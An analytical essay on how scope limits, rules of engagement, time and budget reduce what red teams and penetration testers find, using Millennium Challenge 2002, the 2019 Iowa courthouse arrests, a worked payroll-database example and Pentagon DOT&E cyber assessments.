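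Another planned raid, against a terrorist group, relied on information that the controllers' special operations staff had given directly to Blue. Blue's commander presented the raid at a review on 1 August as evidence that operational net assessment worked, but staff worked backwards to connect it to the database only later. In September, Cash told reporters about a commander who had decided, because of net assessment, to target a few individuals instead of using a large force. He may have been describing the same operation, in which case the public heard a scripted event described as a success for the concept.

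Kernan denied at that briefing that anyone had decided the outcome beforehand. But the command's final report, in a passage that Zenko quotes, says that Red's "free-play was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted" and that this ensured a Blue victory.

### The effect of a reversal

If controllers cancel any Red success that threatens the schedule, Blue will reach the end of the schedule whether its concepts are good or bad, so a Blue victory is not evidence that the concepts work.

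The earlier formula for a clean result can be extended to cover this. Let *r* be the probability that controllers cancel a Red success and that readers of the results never learn of it. The chance that a serious flaw exists after a clean result becomes

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-sd(1-r))}{p(1-sd(1-r)) + 1 - p}$$

With the same illustrative values as before (*p* = 0.5, *s* = 0.6, *d* = 0.8), the chance is 34% if controllers never do this, 43% if they do it half the time and 50% if they always do it. If they always do it, the reader learns nothing from the test, because the chance was already 50% beforehand. A more skilful Red would not help in that case, since *s* and *d* drop out of the formula when *r* = 1.

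When a limit is fixed in advance, as the ban on night attacks was, a reader can form a rough idea from the rule itself of how much it lowers *s* or *d*. To judge the effect of a reversal, the reader has to know what Red would have achieved, and the reversal removes that information. As with the revived commanders at the National Training Center, a reversal does less harm if somebody first records what Red achieved.

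The result of the attack on the fleet is on record because the expert counted the losses promptly, and Kernan confirmed in September that Red had sunk the fleet. There are far fewer results from after 29 July, when the controllers mostly stopped Red before it acted. Red had planned to shoot down V-22 Ospreys, large transport aircraft that show up well on radar, but it never fired, so nobody knows how many it would have hit.

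The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) recalls that Japanese officers rehearsed the Battle of Midway in 1942 with a war game in which they lost several carriers. The umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending the senior officers who had planned the battle, a less respectable reason than Kernan's for refloating the American ships. In the real battle, the carriers sank. The umpires made the warning easier to ignore, but the planners might have ignored it anyway, so the story does not prove that the umpires caused the defeat.

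### Why the controllers intervened

Kernan had live troops waiting in North Carolina, in the California desert and off San Diego, and parts of the armed forces were already fighting in Afghanistan. "I didn't have a lot of choice," he told Zenko, because he had to carry out the invasion. If the simulated fleet had stayed sunk, the paratroopers and marines could not have taken part.

There was still much left to test. An officer quoted in a 2002 press report carried by Dawn said the exercise had to cover 51 separate military initiatives and that "you can't stop the entire game when one side gets too clever". If it had ended in the first week, the services would have learned a lot about one attack and very little about anything else. Bell, whose ships Red had sunk, thought the attack had taught everyone a great lesson, and he later became a strong supporter of red teaming.

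Some restrictions corrected an unfairness to Blue. In a real war, Kernan said, the invasion force would have waited for any chemicals to clear or landed somewhere else. In the exercise, the force had 36 hours and only a few American training areas to choose from. Kernan believed that Van Riper had worked out the schedule and exploited it, as a Red commander could with the convoy timetable at the National Training Center.

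This is a good argument for holding the landing on time, but the landing is not evidence that Blue could have reached the beach. The organisers could also have announced more of the limits. Kernan said Van Riper did not know about some of them because he had concentrated on playing the enemy and did not want more information. A rule issued on the first day, such as "no chemical weapons near the landing zones during these 36 hours", would have protected the same aircraft. Red could have planned around it, and readers would have known what the exercise left out.

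Kernan's main defence was that Van Riper had mistaken an experiment, which tries out new ideas, for an exercise, in which troops practise existing methods against a standard. Cash added that an opposing force differs from a red team, whose job is to attack ideas during their development. He said that as an experimenter he wanted a concept to fail and worked hard to make it fail. But if the purpose is to discover whether a concept fails, that is even more reason to let Red's successes stand, or at least to repeat the attack under corrected conditions. Kernan said he would prefer to test many such concepts in simulation alone, where staff can stop, reset and rerun an event without wasting the troops' time.

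The intervention did less harm to results that did not depend on beating Red. Kernan reported that Blue's commander stayed in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders while flying across the country, except for about 15 minutes when he moved to a ship. This is useful evidence about Blue's communications system even if Red was following a script.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2003) made a similar division based on short presentations of the results, without reviewing the exercise's design or conduct. It was impressed by how quickly a small group of specialists had turned one service's headquarters into an effective joint one. It was not convinced that the exercise had revealed much new about how to carry out effects-based operations, and it could not tell how far Red had been able to threaten Blue's access to the region. It complained that the presentations mixed what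 had happened with judgments and opinions, and advised the command to give a plain account of the fight, including what had gone badly, before explaining what it thought it had learned.

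## Techniques and systems excluded from penetration tests

The controllers of Millennium Challenge invented many of Red's restrictions during the exercise. Penetration testers and their customers agree on most restrictions in writing beforehand, so anyone who reads the results can look up what the rules forbade. It is harder to work out which flaws a restriction kept testers from finding, because a forbidden technique is often the first step towards flaws they were allowed to look for.

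### Writing the scope

Some customers want testers to start with only the company's name and find its network themselves, as a real attacker would. PTES accepts that this would be ideal for realism but advises testers to insist on an explicit list of targets, for legal reasons. Testers who guess wrong about who owns a machine may break into one that belongs to a hospital or a government agency. Even with a list, they should check that the customer owns everything on it, including the email server, the firewall and the hardware that hosts the website, since many companies pay somebody else to run these.

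The customer then signs a Permission to Test, which sets out the scope and warns that testing can crash systems. Testers should not begin until they have the signature.

The customer also has to name the exclusions. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a payroll database, whose name and network address go on the exclude list if the customer thinks it too important to risk. They want the rules to state any banned activity, such as creating or changing files, "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation".

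Rules on technique can be detailed. A customer who allows password cracking should also agree on how the testers will get the passwords, such as from a file on a server or by listening to network traffic. Before a test of a building, PTES has testers ask whether they may pick locks, and whether the guards carry weapons and may use force. Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing* limits the firm's testers to one guess per account per hour when they try likely passwords across many accounts. Many systems lock an account after several wrong guesses, so a careless tester could lock out the whole workforce. A patient attacker would also guess slowly to avoid notice, so this limit probably causes testers to miss little.

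Some customers allow testing only in the evening or at weekends, when a crash would disturb fewer people. Fewer defenders are likely to be at work then, so a test at those times gives a poor idea of how the day staff would react to an intruder.

The criteria for stopping a test can include signs of a real intruder, and the rules also specify who can authorize the testers to resume. Testers can also stop short of a harmful act. If they reach a file of medical records, PTES suggests that they take a screenshot of the file's permissions without opening it. The customer still learns that the records were exposed, so this limit barely reduces what the test finds.

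### An ambiguous scope in Iowa

A penetration test is legal only if someone entitled to authorize it has permitted what the testers do. In Iowa in 2019, both the scope of the permission and the authority of those who gave it were in doubt.

The state's Judicial Branch had hired Coalfire, a security firm from Colorado, to test its buildings and computer systems. After midnight on 11 September, two Coalfire employees, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, found an unlocked door at the Dallas County Courthouse. They closed it and let it lock, then slipped a plastic cutting board through the crack and worked the latch open. An alarm went off, and they waited for the police.

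KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) reports that the contract allowed the two testers to pose as staff, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas, but not to force doors open or subvert alarms. They showed deputies an authorisation letter with phone numbers for state employees who could vouch for them, and the deputies seemed satisfied.

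Then the county sheriff arrived. He thought the men had forced the door because they had used a tool on it, and he believed they had tried to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denies. One of the contacts on the letter did not answer the phone. Another said he did not believe the men had permission for physical intrusions. The men spent nearly a day in jail before their release on $100,000 bail. Prosecutors later reduced the felony burglary charges to trespass, and dropped those in January 2020.

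Associated Press (2019) reported that a law firm hired by the court system to investigate found the contract's language ambiguous and saw no ill intent on either side. Court officials said they had not expected anyone to test the buildings at night, but in *De Mercurio and Wynn’s Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the two men maintain that the customer had specifically asked them to focus on covert entry after hours. They have an obvious interest in this version, but both accounts could be true, because information technology staff had arranged the contract and other officials may not have known what those staff wanted.

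Clearer wording could have settled the questions about the hours, and perhaps the cutting board, but not whether the Judicial Branch had the right to authorise the entry at all. The county provides the courthouse's security, and the investigators found it unclear whether the state's authority over its courtrooms and judges' chambers extended to the rest of the building. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that his company had not known that the state owned some things and the county others. For computer networks, Scarfone and colleagues had advised in 2008 that if part of a target sits on somebody else's network, that network's owner usually has to consent in writing as well.

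Nobody had warned the local police either. McAndrew said the customer had asked Coalfire not to, and state officials never did. He expected his company to insist on a warning in future tests of public bodies. A warning would protect the testers, but if the sheriff's deputies guard the courthouse, it would also alert some of the people whose response the test is meant to measure. Telling only one senior officer, who keeps the test secret until somebody calls, would avoid most of the problem.

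In October 2019 Iowa's chief justice ordered a lawyer to review every testing contract and told court administrators to confer with local officials, which addressed the ambiguity about what testers were authorized to do. He also narrowed the scope of tests by banning break-ins and any entry outside business hours. De Mercurio and Wynn had got into every building they tried, often easily by their own account. A later test that followed the order could find no problems even though no one had checked whether intruders could still get in at night.

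The ban addressed a serious risk, since a deputy who meets an apparent burglar in the dark may shoot. But De Mercurio and Wynn, who now work together at a testing company, argue that such restrictions "create blind spots", and on this narrow point they are clearly right. Dallas County settled their lawsuit in January 2026, for $600,000 according to their lawyer, as cited in the DataBreaches.Net item *IA*.

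### Five routes to a payroll database

Suppose a company wants to know whether a stranger could read its payroll database. There are five routes to the data, but nobody at the company knows this.

| Route | First step | Flaw behind the first step | Exclusion that removes the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A phishing email to an employee | An administrator's password saved in a shared folder | Social engineering |
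| B | A flaw in the remote-access server | The same password | None |
| C | A flaw in the live payslip website | The website's own account can read the whole database | Production systems |
| D | A phone call that deceives the help desk | A new password is enough to log in to payroll, with no second check | Social engineering |
| E | A stolen password for a supplier's account | The account has access to payroll that the supplier doesn't need | Suppliers |

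The company excludes social engineering to spare its staff, production (live) systems to avoid outages, and suppliers because it has no right to authorize attacks on their machines. Taken literally, a ban on production systems would also cover the remote-access server and the database, leaving nothing to test. If the ban covers only live web applications, as we assume here, Route B is the only route left.

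The first step of route B is a flaw in the server through which employees connect from home. If the company repaired the flaw the week before, or the testers miss it, they never reach the office network or open the shared folder containing the administrator's password. The final report can still truthfully list that folder as in scope. A month later, an employee could click on a malicious email and an attacker could follow route A to the same password.

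Excluding a step therefore hides the flaws behind it as well as the step itself. Some invented numbers give an idea of the size of the effect. Say the testers have a 40% chance of getting through the remote-access server and, if the rules allow phishing, a 90% chance of fooling at least one employee. Once inside, they have an 80% chance of finding the password. If success at one way in is independent of success at the other, the results are:

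| Rules | Chance of getting inside | Chance of finding the password |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing excluded | 40% | 32% |
| Phishing allowed | 94% | 75% |
| Company gives the testers an employee's account | 100% | 80% |

In the earlier formula for a clean result, the ban on phishing lowers *s* because it puts deception of employees and the help desk out of scope. It also lowers *d*, the chance of finding a flaw that is in scope, because testers are now less than half as likely to find the password. A customer who estimates the damage by counting excluded systems will miss the drop in *d*.

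Testers can record how far they got. If they write "shared folders: in scope, not reached" rather than "shared folders: no findings", the company knows that the folders were not tested.

The same structure can work in the company's favour. If the testers get through the remote-access server, they will probably find the password, and removing it also blocks route A, even though the rules forbid phishing emails. An exclusion does the most harm when the permitted ways in are hard to breach and the network behind them is weak.

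### Social engineering

People played some part in 62% of the breaches in the newest edition of Verizon's annual study of data breaches, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). The edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025.

That number is too broad to measure what a ban on social engineering hides. DomainTools (2025) reproduces a breakdown from the previous year's edition, in which the human element included credential abuse (32%), social engineering (23%), errors (14%) and malware that somebody helped to run (7%), with some overlap. An employee who sends a spreadsheet to the wrong customer would count as an error, which no phishing test would have found.

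NINJIO, a company that sells security training, gives a narrower figure from the 2026 edition, in which social engineering accounted for 16% of breach patterns. This may understate the relevant share, because a breach that starts with social engineering can be counted in a different category. The relevant share is probably between 16% and 62%.

Purely technical tests may now cover more of the danger than they used to. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), 31% of breaches began with software flaws, which had overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way in. But that figure covers many organisations, and a company with well-maintained software and a careless help desk should worry much more about the help desk. The figure also doesn't show how much tests miss in practice. That depends on how often customers exclude each route, and neither PTES nor Scarfone and colleagues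 give numbers for that.

*Don’t include social engineering in penetration tests* (2017), a blog post based on its author's experience, argues for excluding social engineering. The author saw companies reprimand employees who had clicked on a tester's email, and one employee was berated at a company meeting. Some testers behaved worse than the managers. One broke an engineer's car window to steal a laptop. Another followed an employee home about half a dozen times to attack her home network. She thought she had a stalker and called the police, and she later quit her job.

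The author estimates that about half of the tests with social engineering involved behaviour that was at least borderline, but concedes that the sample may be biased and the true rate could be 5 or 10%. Even that lower rate would be a good reason for strict rules. It is a weaker reason to ban social engineering completely, because a customer could forbid contact outside work and attacks on personal devices but still allow emails to work addresses.

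The post also argues that the result of a phishing test is a foregone conclusion. Every organisation has employees who will fall for phishing, so a company that pays for a test learns nothing new. The usual response is more training, which the author thinks does little good.

This argument is fairly convincing for route A but much less so for route D. A help desk might give a stranger a new password over the phone because its procedures are weak or because staff don't follow them, and a company can fix both problems, for example by calling employees back on a number it already has. Scarfone and colleagues cite failure to follow standard procedures as an example of what social engineering tests reveal. Even according to the post, a careful review after a phishing attack can lead to useful changes, such as login methods that are harder to phish.

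If a company excludes phishing from a penetration test because phishing is sure to succeed, it should read the test's results as though phishing had succeeded. Taking comfort from a report in which nobody got in would contradict its reason for the exclusion.

Customers who do allow social engineering usually limit it. PTES says they should approve every pretext in writing, and acknowledges that many successful attacks use offers of pornography, Viagra or free gadgets that a company may not want to send to its staff. A company that permits only test emails may also be measuring the skill its staff have practised most. Verizon reports that people click 40% more often on mobile devices and that attackers are moving to fake texts and phone calls as employees get better at spotting bad emails.

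### Production systems

Penetration testers use real attacks, which can crash a live server or expose private data. If a technique is likely to cause an outage, Scarfone and colleagues suggest testing a similar non-production system instead and replacing real records there with invented ones. They warn that the two environments usually differ in some ways, so testers can miss flaws.

Suppose the payslip website has a copy for testing, which engineers built last month from the current software. The live site has run for six years. During an outage three years ago, somebody gave its database account extra privileges to get salaries out on time, and nobody removed them. Both sites run the same software, so testers can find programming errors by testing the copy, but they won't find the extra privileges, which exist only on the live site. The copy is probably also cut off from the bank and the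 company's other systems, so the testers can't see where an attacker would go next.

Differences between systems often cause vulnerabilities. The root causes that Scarfone and colleagues list include inconsistent security settings on similar systems and failure to patch every machine that needs it. A test of one clean copy is badly suited to finding either. It can also produce false alarms, for instance if the engineers gave the copy an easy password because it held no real data.

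For systems that must stay available, PTES recommends running stress tests in an environment identical to the live one. This is good advice where it is possible, but keeping two environments identical for years is difficult.

The case for excluding a system depends on how much harm an outage would do. If an online shop sells $20,000 of goods an hour and a test has a 2% chance of taking it down for five hours, the expected loss in sales is $2,000. Many shops might accept that to test the system that criminals will actually attack. A hospital that could lose access to patients' records for five hours has much more reason to refuse. Under PTES, testers ask how long repairs usually take and when administrators last restored a backup, and the answers give a good idea of how long an outage would last. If a company excludes a system because nobody knows whether the backups work, the report should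 include that as a finding.

Liability for damage also affects which systems are tested. Under the PTES permission document, the customer agrees not to hold the testers liable for crashes, which gives the customer a reason to exclude fragile systems. Scarfone and colleagues suggest that outside testers should bear some of the risk and may have to pay for damage. That might persuade a nervous customer to widen the scope, but the testers would then have a reason to test fragile systems less aggressively, and the list of exclusions wouldn't show that they had done so.

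Companies can often reduce the danger of a test without excluding techniques or systems, by testing at quiet hours, limiting the rate of attacks or having testers stop before a destructive step. Some financial regulators even require supervised tests on live systems.

Even a live system may not be in its usual state during a test. Scarfone and colleagues describe administrators who tighten the settings before an assessment and restore the old ones afterwards, so the testers examine a configuration that exists only while they are there. The suggested remedy is to test without notice, at least occasionally.

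### Suppliers

The exclusion of suppliers is different because the customer often has no choice. A company can't give permission to attack its cloud provider, and PTES tells testers to get the provider's consent separately. Providers have good reason to be careful, since they may keep several customers' data on one physical machine, where a test for one customer could harm the others.

Third parties were involved in 48% of breaches in Verizon's 2026 DBIR, according to eSecurity Planet. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) reports that the share had already doubled from 15% to 30% in the previous edition. These figures cover more than attackers logging in through a supplier's account, but they still suggest that excluding suppliers from a penetration test is more than a minor omission.

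The scope can also exclude the servers a website runs on. If a web host owns them and has agreed only to a test of the website, PTES says testers should explain to the customer that the test will not reveal flaws in the underlying infrastructure, even though an attacker could use those flaws to take over the site.

In the payroll example, the supplier controls only half of route E. How an attacker might steal the supplier's password depends on the supplier's security, and testing that requires the supplier's consent. The company controls the settings that determine what the account can do after login. It can create a test account with the same privileges and let the testers use it without touching any of the supplier's machines. A "no suppliers" rule excludes this second half of the route as well, although there is no legal reason to exclude it.

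An attacker may also just pretend to be a supplier. DomainTools points out that someone who learns of a business relationship from a breach could send messages from an address that looks like the supplier's. Testing this doesn't require the supplier's consent, but a ban on social engineering would rule it out.

### Assumed breach

In an assumed-breach test, the testers start with a foothold inside the system. Scarfone and colleagues describe a version in which testers play a malicious insider. The testers get some access to the internal network and the information that an ordinary employee, or sometimes an administrator, would have.

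*Don't include social engineering in penetration tests* recommends replacing phishing with a simulated theft of credentials. The company picks an employee, asks for permission and keeps the arrangement secret. The employee later gives the testers a username and password, which they use as if they had stolen them. The defenders might get 24 hours to notice the intrusion on their own. The employee then reports a suspected phishing attack, and the testers see how the security team responds.

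Because nobody made a mistake, nobody has to feel foolish or fear for their job. The investigation has to address what happened after the login and can't end by recommending more training.

Assumed breach can make up for a ban on a technique, and for the payroll company it restores most of route A. The testers start on the office network, and their chance of finding the administrator's password rises from 32% to 80% under the earlier assumptions. A payroll clerk's account would let them test what follows a successful call to the help desk, and a copy of the supplier's account would let them test the later steps of route E. Assumed breach doesn't help when the flaw is on a banned system, as in route C, where the testers would have to start on the live web server that the company has put off limits.

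It also leaves the first step untested. The company won't know whether the help desk checks callers' identities, whether its filters stop phishing emails or how quickly employees report them. This makes it hard for the company to rank the routes, because two may look equally bad from the inside even if one takes an attacker a single phone call and the other takes months.

What the testers find also depends on which account they start from. If the company gives them the account of a marketing employee who can't open the shared folder, they may miss the password again. A real attacker can phish fifty people and use whichever account is most useful. The company could let the testers choose from a list of willing employees in different departments, or repeat the exercise with several accounts, though each account takes time from a test that is usually short.

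## How time and budget limit what testers find

A test with a broad scope can still end before the testers have examined most of what it covers. A company may pay for only a few days of testing, while a real attacker can keep trying for months. How much this difference matters depends on how long the system's flaws take to find.

### The discovery curve

Suppose a team finds flaw *i* at a constant rate of *r*ᵢ per day, so that finding it takes 1/*r*ᵢ days on average. The chance that the team has found it by day *t* is 1 − e^(−*r*ᵢ*t*), and adding up these chances gives the expected number of flaws found by then:

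$$N(t) = \sum_i \left(1 - e^{-r_i t}\right)$$

The table describes a hypothetical system with 30 flaws. The average time the testers need to find each flaw is 2 days for ten of them, 20 days for another ten and 200 days for the last ten. The testers look for all the flaws at once, and the owner then repairs every one they find. The last column gives the chance that an attacker who works as fast as the testers will find at least one remaining flaw in five days.

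| Length of test | 2-day flaws found | 20-day flaws found | 200-day flaws found | Total found | Attacker's chance in 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 9.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 11.6 | 95% |
| 10 days | 9.9 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 14.4 | 82% |
| 100 days | 10.0 | 9.9 | 3.9 | 23.9 | 15% |
| 365 days | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 28.4 | 4% |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

A test twenty times as long as the five-day test finds only about twice as many flaws. However, almost four fifths of the flaws found in five days are easy ones, while easy flaws make up only a third of the total. Someone reading the results might wrongly conclude that the system's problems are mostly simple mistakes, because the short test favors flaws that the team can find quickly.

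The last column is worse for the owner than the totals suggest, because the five-day test removed more than a third of the flaws but the attacker needs only one of the 18 or so that remain. The length of the test helps determine *d* in the earlier formula for a clean result. Here *d* is 92% for a 2-day flaw and 2.5% for a 200-day flaw, a difference that a single average would hide.

The cost of finding each new flaw rises quickly. If the team charges $10,000 a day, the next flaw costs about $1,800 to find at the start of the test, $12,000 after five days, $26,000 after ten and almost $300,000 after a hundred. A customer may reasonably stop after a week or two because of this cost, but the cost gives little evidence of how many flaws remain.

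Real discovery rates vary during a test. Testers often spend the first days getting accounts to work and learning how the system is organized. If that takes two days out of five, the expected number of finds drops from 11.6 to 9.3. But one discovery can speed up the next, as when a break-in through the remote-access server let the testers search the payroll company's shared folders. The exact numbers matter less than the shape of the curve, which flattens whenever some flaws are much harder to find than others.

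### Estimating what remains

Nobody knows the discovery rates before a test, but the testers' reports give some information about them. If several people search separately and keep reporting the same flaws, they have probably found most of what their methods can find. If nearly every report is new, they have probably found only a small share of it.

The Good–Turing estimate turns this into a number. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea. The chance that the next report will describe a new flaw is approximately the number of flaws reported exactly once, divided by the total number of reports:

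$$P(\text{next report is new}) \approx \frac{n_1}{n}$$

Suppose six testers work separately and file 20 reports. Eight flaws appear in one report each, and four appear in three reports each. Dividing the number of flaws reported once by the number of reports gives an estimated 8/20, or 40%, chance that the next report will describe a new flaw. If the customer hires more testers and eventually has 60 reports, with only three flaws reported once, the estimate falls to 3/60, or 5%.

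The estimate requires duplicate finds, which a single team usually removes before it writes its final report. Testers who talk to each other or run the same scanner will produce extra duplicates that make the search look more complete than it is. A low estimate means that new finds will be rare, not that few flaws remain. In the worked example, a team that has tested for 100 days will wait about a month for its next find even though six flaws are left. The estimate also covers only the kinds of search the testers were allowed to make, so it doesn't apply to excluded systems.

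A customer who hires only one team can at least ask when the testers found each flaw. If they found two serious flaws on the last afternoon, a longer test would probably have found more.

Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies this reasoning to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many generated inputs and watches for crashes. It treats the software's behaviours as species and the fuzzer as an ecologist collecting samples. An ecologist who keeps catching new species of beetle knows that the forest holds more, and a tester can similarly estimate how much behaviour a fuzzer has yet to trigger. The tester can then estimate the remaining risk even when the fuzzer has run for a week and found no vulnerability.

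In *Fuzzing* (2020), Böhme and Brandon Falk used almost 300 open-source programs to measure how much more computing power it takes to keep finding new bugs. Twice as many machines find the same known bugs in about half the time, but finding a steadily growing number of new bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. Similarly, in the worked example, going from 10 days of testing to 100 finds between nine and ten more flaws. If the system had another ten flaws that took 2,000 days each to find, going from 100 days to 1,000 would find about as many again.

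Fuzzers are easier to study than people because they don't get tired, change their approach or learn from what they find. Human testers with a good idea might avoid the exponential growth in effort needed to find more bugs for a while, but a customer can't plan when that idea will come.

### Short exercises at the Pentagon

The best field evidence on human testers comes from the office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which checks whether weapons and networks work in realistic conditions and reports to Congress each year. The office pays for red teams to attack military networks during exercises. Many of these exercises are at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region, such as the Pacific, or for a function, such as transport.

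Most of the tests and exercises lasted one or two weeks, according to DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* for fiscal year 2017. A five-day exercise was "barely long enough" to confirm that troops could carry out their basic missions even without a cyberattack, so commands usually trained without serious disruption to their networks. DOT&E worried that this gave them false confidence. The red teams that had longer to plan and carry out their attacks that year "often found more vulnerabilities" and better understood how the flaws would affect military operations.

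Shortage of time led to other restrictions. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* for 2015 reported that the people in charge of exercises seldom let red teams attack as fully as an advanced enemy would. They also often refused to let the teams act on stolen information, for example by using it for a simulated strike. DOT&E thought this was because each exercise had many other training objectives, and those in charge had said they feared cyberattacks would interfere with them. That fear is reasonable in a five-day exercise, where a one-day network outage can eliminate a fifth of the training.

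The people running the exercises relaxed the restrictions only slowly. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* for 2014 described more realistic attacks than in earlier years, but red teams could mostly just break in and steal information, and rarely shut anything down. By 2022, ten years after the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered realistic cyber conditions in all major exercises, most exercises included some kind of cyber adversary. But DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for that year reported that effects realistic enough to stress leaders and defenders were still "seldom permitted". DOT&E therefore had little data on whether troops could keep fighting through an advanced attack.

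### A red team that works all year

DOT&E's main answer to short exercises was the Persistent Cyber Opposing Force, a group of red teams that could attack a command's networks throughout the year. Before attacking a military network, a red team needs rules of engagement, which the Pentagon calls ground rules in this context. Officials had been writing separate rules for each event, network and team, and the paperwork delayed tests and exercises. DOT&E reported that in 2014 the leaders of Pacific Command, Cyber Command and Strategic Command agreed to a set of rules that stayed in force between events.

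This gave the testers more time without making any exercise longer. A year-round team could explore a network slowly and quietly, as a patient attacker would, and keep whatever access it gained. By 2023, the year-round teams were handing their access to the red teams in the exercises, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for that year. The red teams could then spend their one or two weeks attacking from inside the network, as in an assumed-breach test, but with access that another team had gained by actually breaking in.

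In 2015 the force found an important vulnerability in networks that supported Pacific Command, while no formal test or exercise was under way. The testers explained the flaw to the network operators, worked with them on a fix and later checked that it had worked. DOT&E said the force had helped the command find critical flaws that might otherwise have stayed hidden. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* for 2018 again described the longer assessments as more thorough and closer to the real threat.

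The discovery curve predicts this, but the evidence is observational and mostly lacks published counts. DOT&E didn't randomly assign similar networks to short and long tests, and its public reports don't compare the number of flaws found per week. A command that agrees to year-round attacks may differ from one that refuses. The persistent teams also had broader permission and sometimes better tools, so the extra time may not fully explain their results. DOT&E also sponsored the force and was asking for more money for red teams, which gave it a reason to emphasize their successes.

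DOT&E could make a better comparison by having one team test a network for eight weeks and date each discovery, then counting how many of the flaws had appeared by the end of the first week. Repeating this on ten or twenty networks would give a discovery curve. The curve would be an imperfect guide to one-week tests, because a team with eight weeks may start more slowly, but it would be much more informative than the statement that longer tests often find more.

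Staff shortages also limit testers, because permission to attack all year doesn't help much when the team is busy elsewhere. In 2021 DOT&E paid for year-round operations at six commands, but there were so few planners and operators that it called the work more "part-time" than persistent, according to its *Cyber Assessment Program* for that year.

### People, skill and tools

A larger budget can partly make up for limited time by paying for more testers. In the worked example, two equally skilled testers searching independently for five days find about 14.4 flaws, as many as one tester would find in ten days. But some work can't be divided. If an attack depends on an administrator logging in, and the administrator is on holiday until Monday, adding testers won't shorten the wait.

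Hiring more testers of the same kind also leaves most of the hard flaws unfound. Suppose the customer instead hires one specialist, who needs 20 days on average to find each of the hardest flaws, compared with 200 for an ordinary tester. In five days the specialist finds about 13.6 flaws, slightly fewer than two ordinary testers, so a customer who compares only the totals will hire the pair. But 2.2 of the specialist's flaws are from the hardest group, compared with 0.5 of the pair's.

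A team may also face a barrier that more time won't overcome. In a 2015 exercise, defensive systems were blocking the Persistent Cyber Opposing Force. The team's exploits from public sources no longer worked, and intelligence analysts judged that the enemy the team was playing would have better ones. DOT&E brought in tools from two specialist developers, and the team got through. Without those tools, the same defences would have looked much better than they were.

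Testers can miss an easily exploited flaw for years if they lack the right equipment. In 2017 DOT&E listed radio-frequency testing among the areas that needed more tools and expertise. In 2022 and 2023, red teams were sending malicious data to systems by radio, and they found that relatively simple attacks could seriously disrupt missions. A team that knew only ordinary computer networks could have tested the same systems for a year without finding these attacks.

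The Pentagon's red teams had little time to learn such skills. One Army team took part in more than 200 events in 2018, about four a week. It met its goals in most of them, but DOT&E saw a growing number of cases where it needed more time, partly because defences had improved and partly because it had too little time to prepare. The best teams were overscheduled, and the red teams lacked the time and money to develop new tools. In several cases no red team was available at all.

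Many experienced testers left for companies that paid more or required less travel. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* for 2019 described a "widening gap" between the red teams and the foreign governments they were supposed to imitate. Two years later DOT&E compared its teams with what intelligence agencies knew about advanced attackers. The most common gaps included too little time on the network, limited tools and unrealistic rules of engagement. These gaps make each other worse, since a team with poor tools needs more time and can't build better tools without free time.

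Skilled people miss vulnerabilities even when they have time to look. Edmundson and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application with known vulnerabilities. None found every vulnerability, and the more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more effective. Reading code is different from attacking a live network, but the result is a reason to doubt that one good tester will find everything in even a small system. It also suggests spending part of a budget on a second tester who works separately. The overlap between the two testers' findings can then be used for a Good–Turing estimate.

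The newest Pentagon report, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), shows that limited resources still affect testing, though it covers much more than computer security. DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations of military systems, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, proportions similar to those of the previous nine years. The limitations it found included networks that cyber testers were not allowed to touch. DOT&E also rejected one test plan and one longer-term test strategy, before either had produced results, because there were too few resources to check the simulations they relied on.

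### The case for a short test

A short test protects much better against hurried attackers than against patient ones. The attacker in the table would spend five days on one target, but many criminals would move on long before that. In the worked example, an attacker who gives up after half a day has a 94% chance of finding a flaw if the target has not been tested. A five-day test followed by repairs cuts that to 33%, because it removes most of the flaws that a hurried attacker would find.

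Evidence from the Pentagon supports this defence, at least for poorly protected systems. In 2014 red teams playing attackers with beginner or intermediate skills were able to put many military missions at risk. In 2015 testers kept finding the same four problems: badly protected passwords and other credentials, incorrect settings, missing software updates, and excessive trust between connected systems. Organisations can start fixing these without a 200-day test. In 2018 DOT&E described credential theft as one of the most common steps leading to real data breaches.

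The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed Pentagon tests of weapons under development. Its report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (GAO-19-128, 2018), describes similar weaknesses. In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a system and a day to take full control of it. In another, the testers guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Some officials responsible for the weapons believed their systems were secure and dismissed test results as unrealistic.

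Those testers had enough time to show that the weapons had a problem, but they needed more time or a wider test to show how large it was. GAO concluded that the flaws the Pentagon knew about were probably a fraction of the total, because some weapons had not gone through any such test and the tests did not cover the full range of threats.

Longer testing is also a poor use of money if nobody fixes the flaws that a short test found. GAO described one weapon on which only one of 20 previously identified flaws had been corrected. The organisation responsible would gain more from an engineer to make repairs than from another week of testing. At a major command in 2018, senior leaders made repairs a priority and fixed every flaw from an assessment within 60 days, and the testers then confirmed the fixes. Because the command acted on the findings, it had a reason to invite the testers back.

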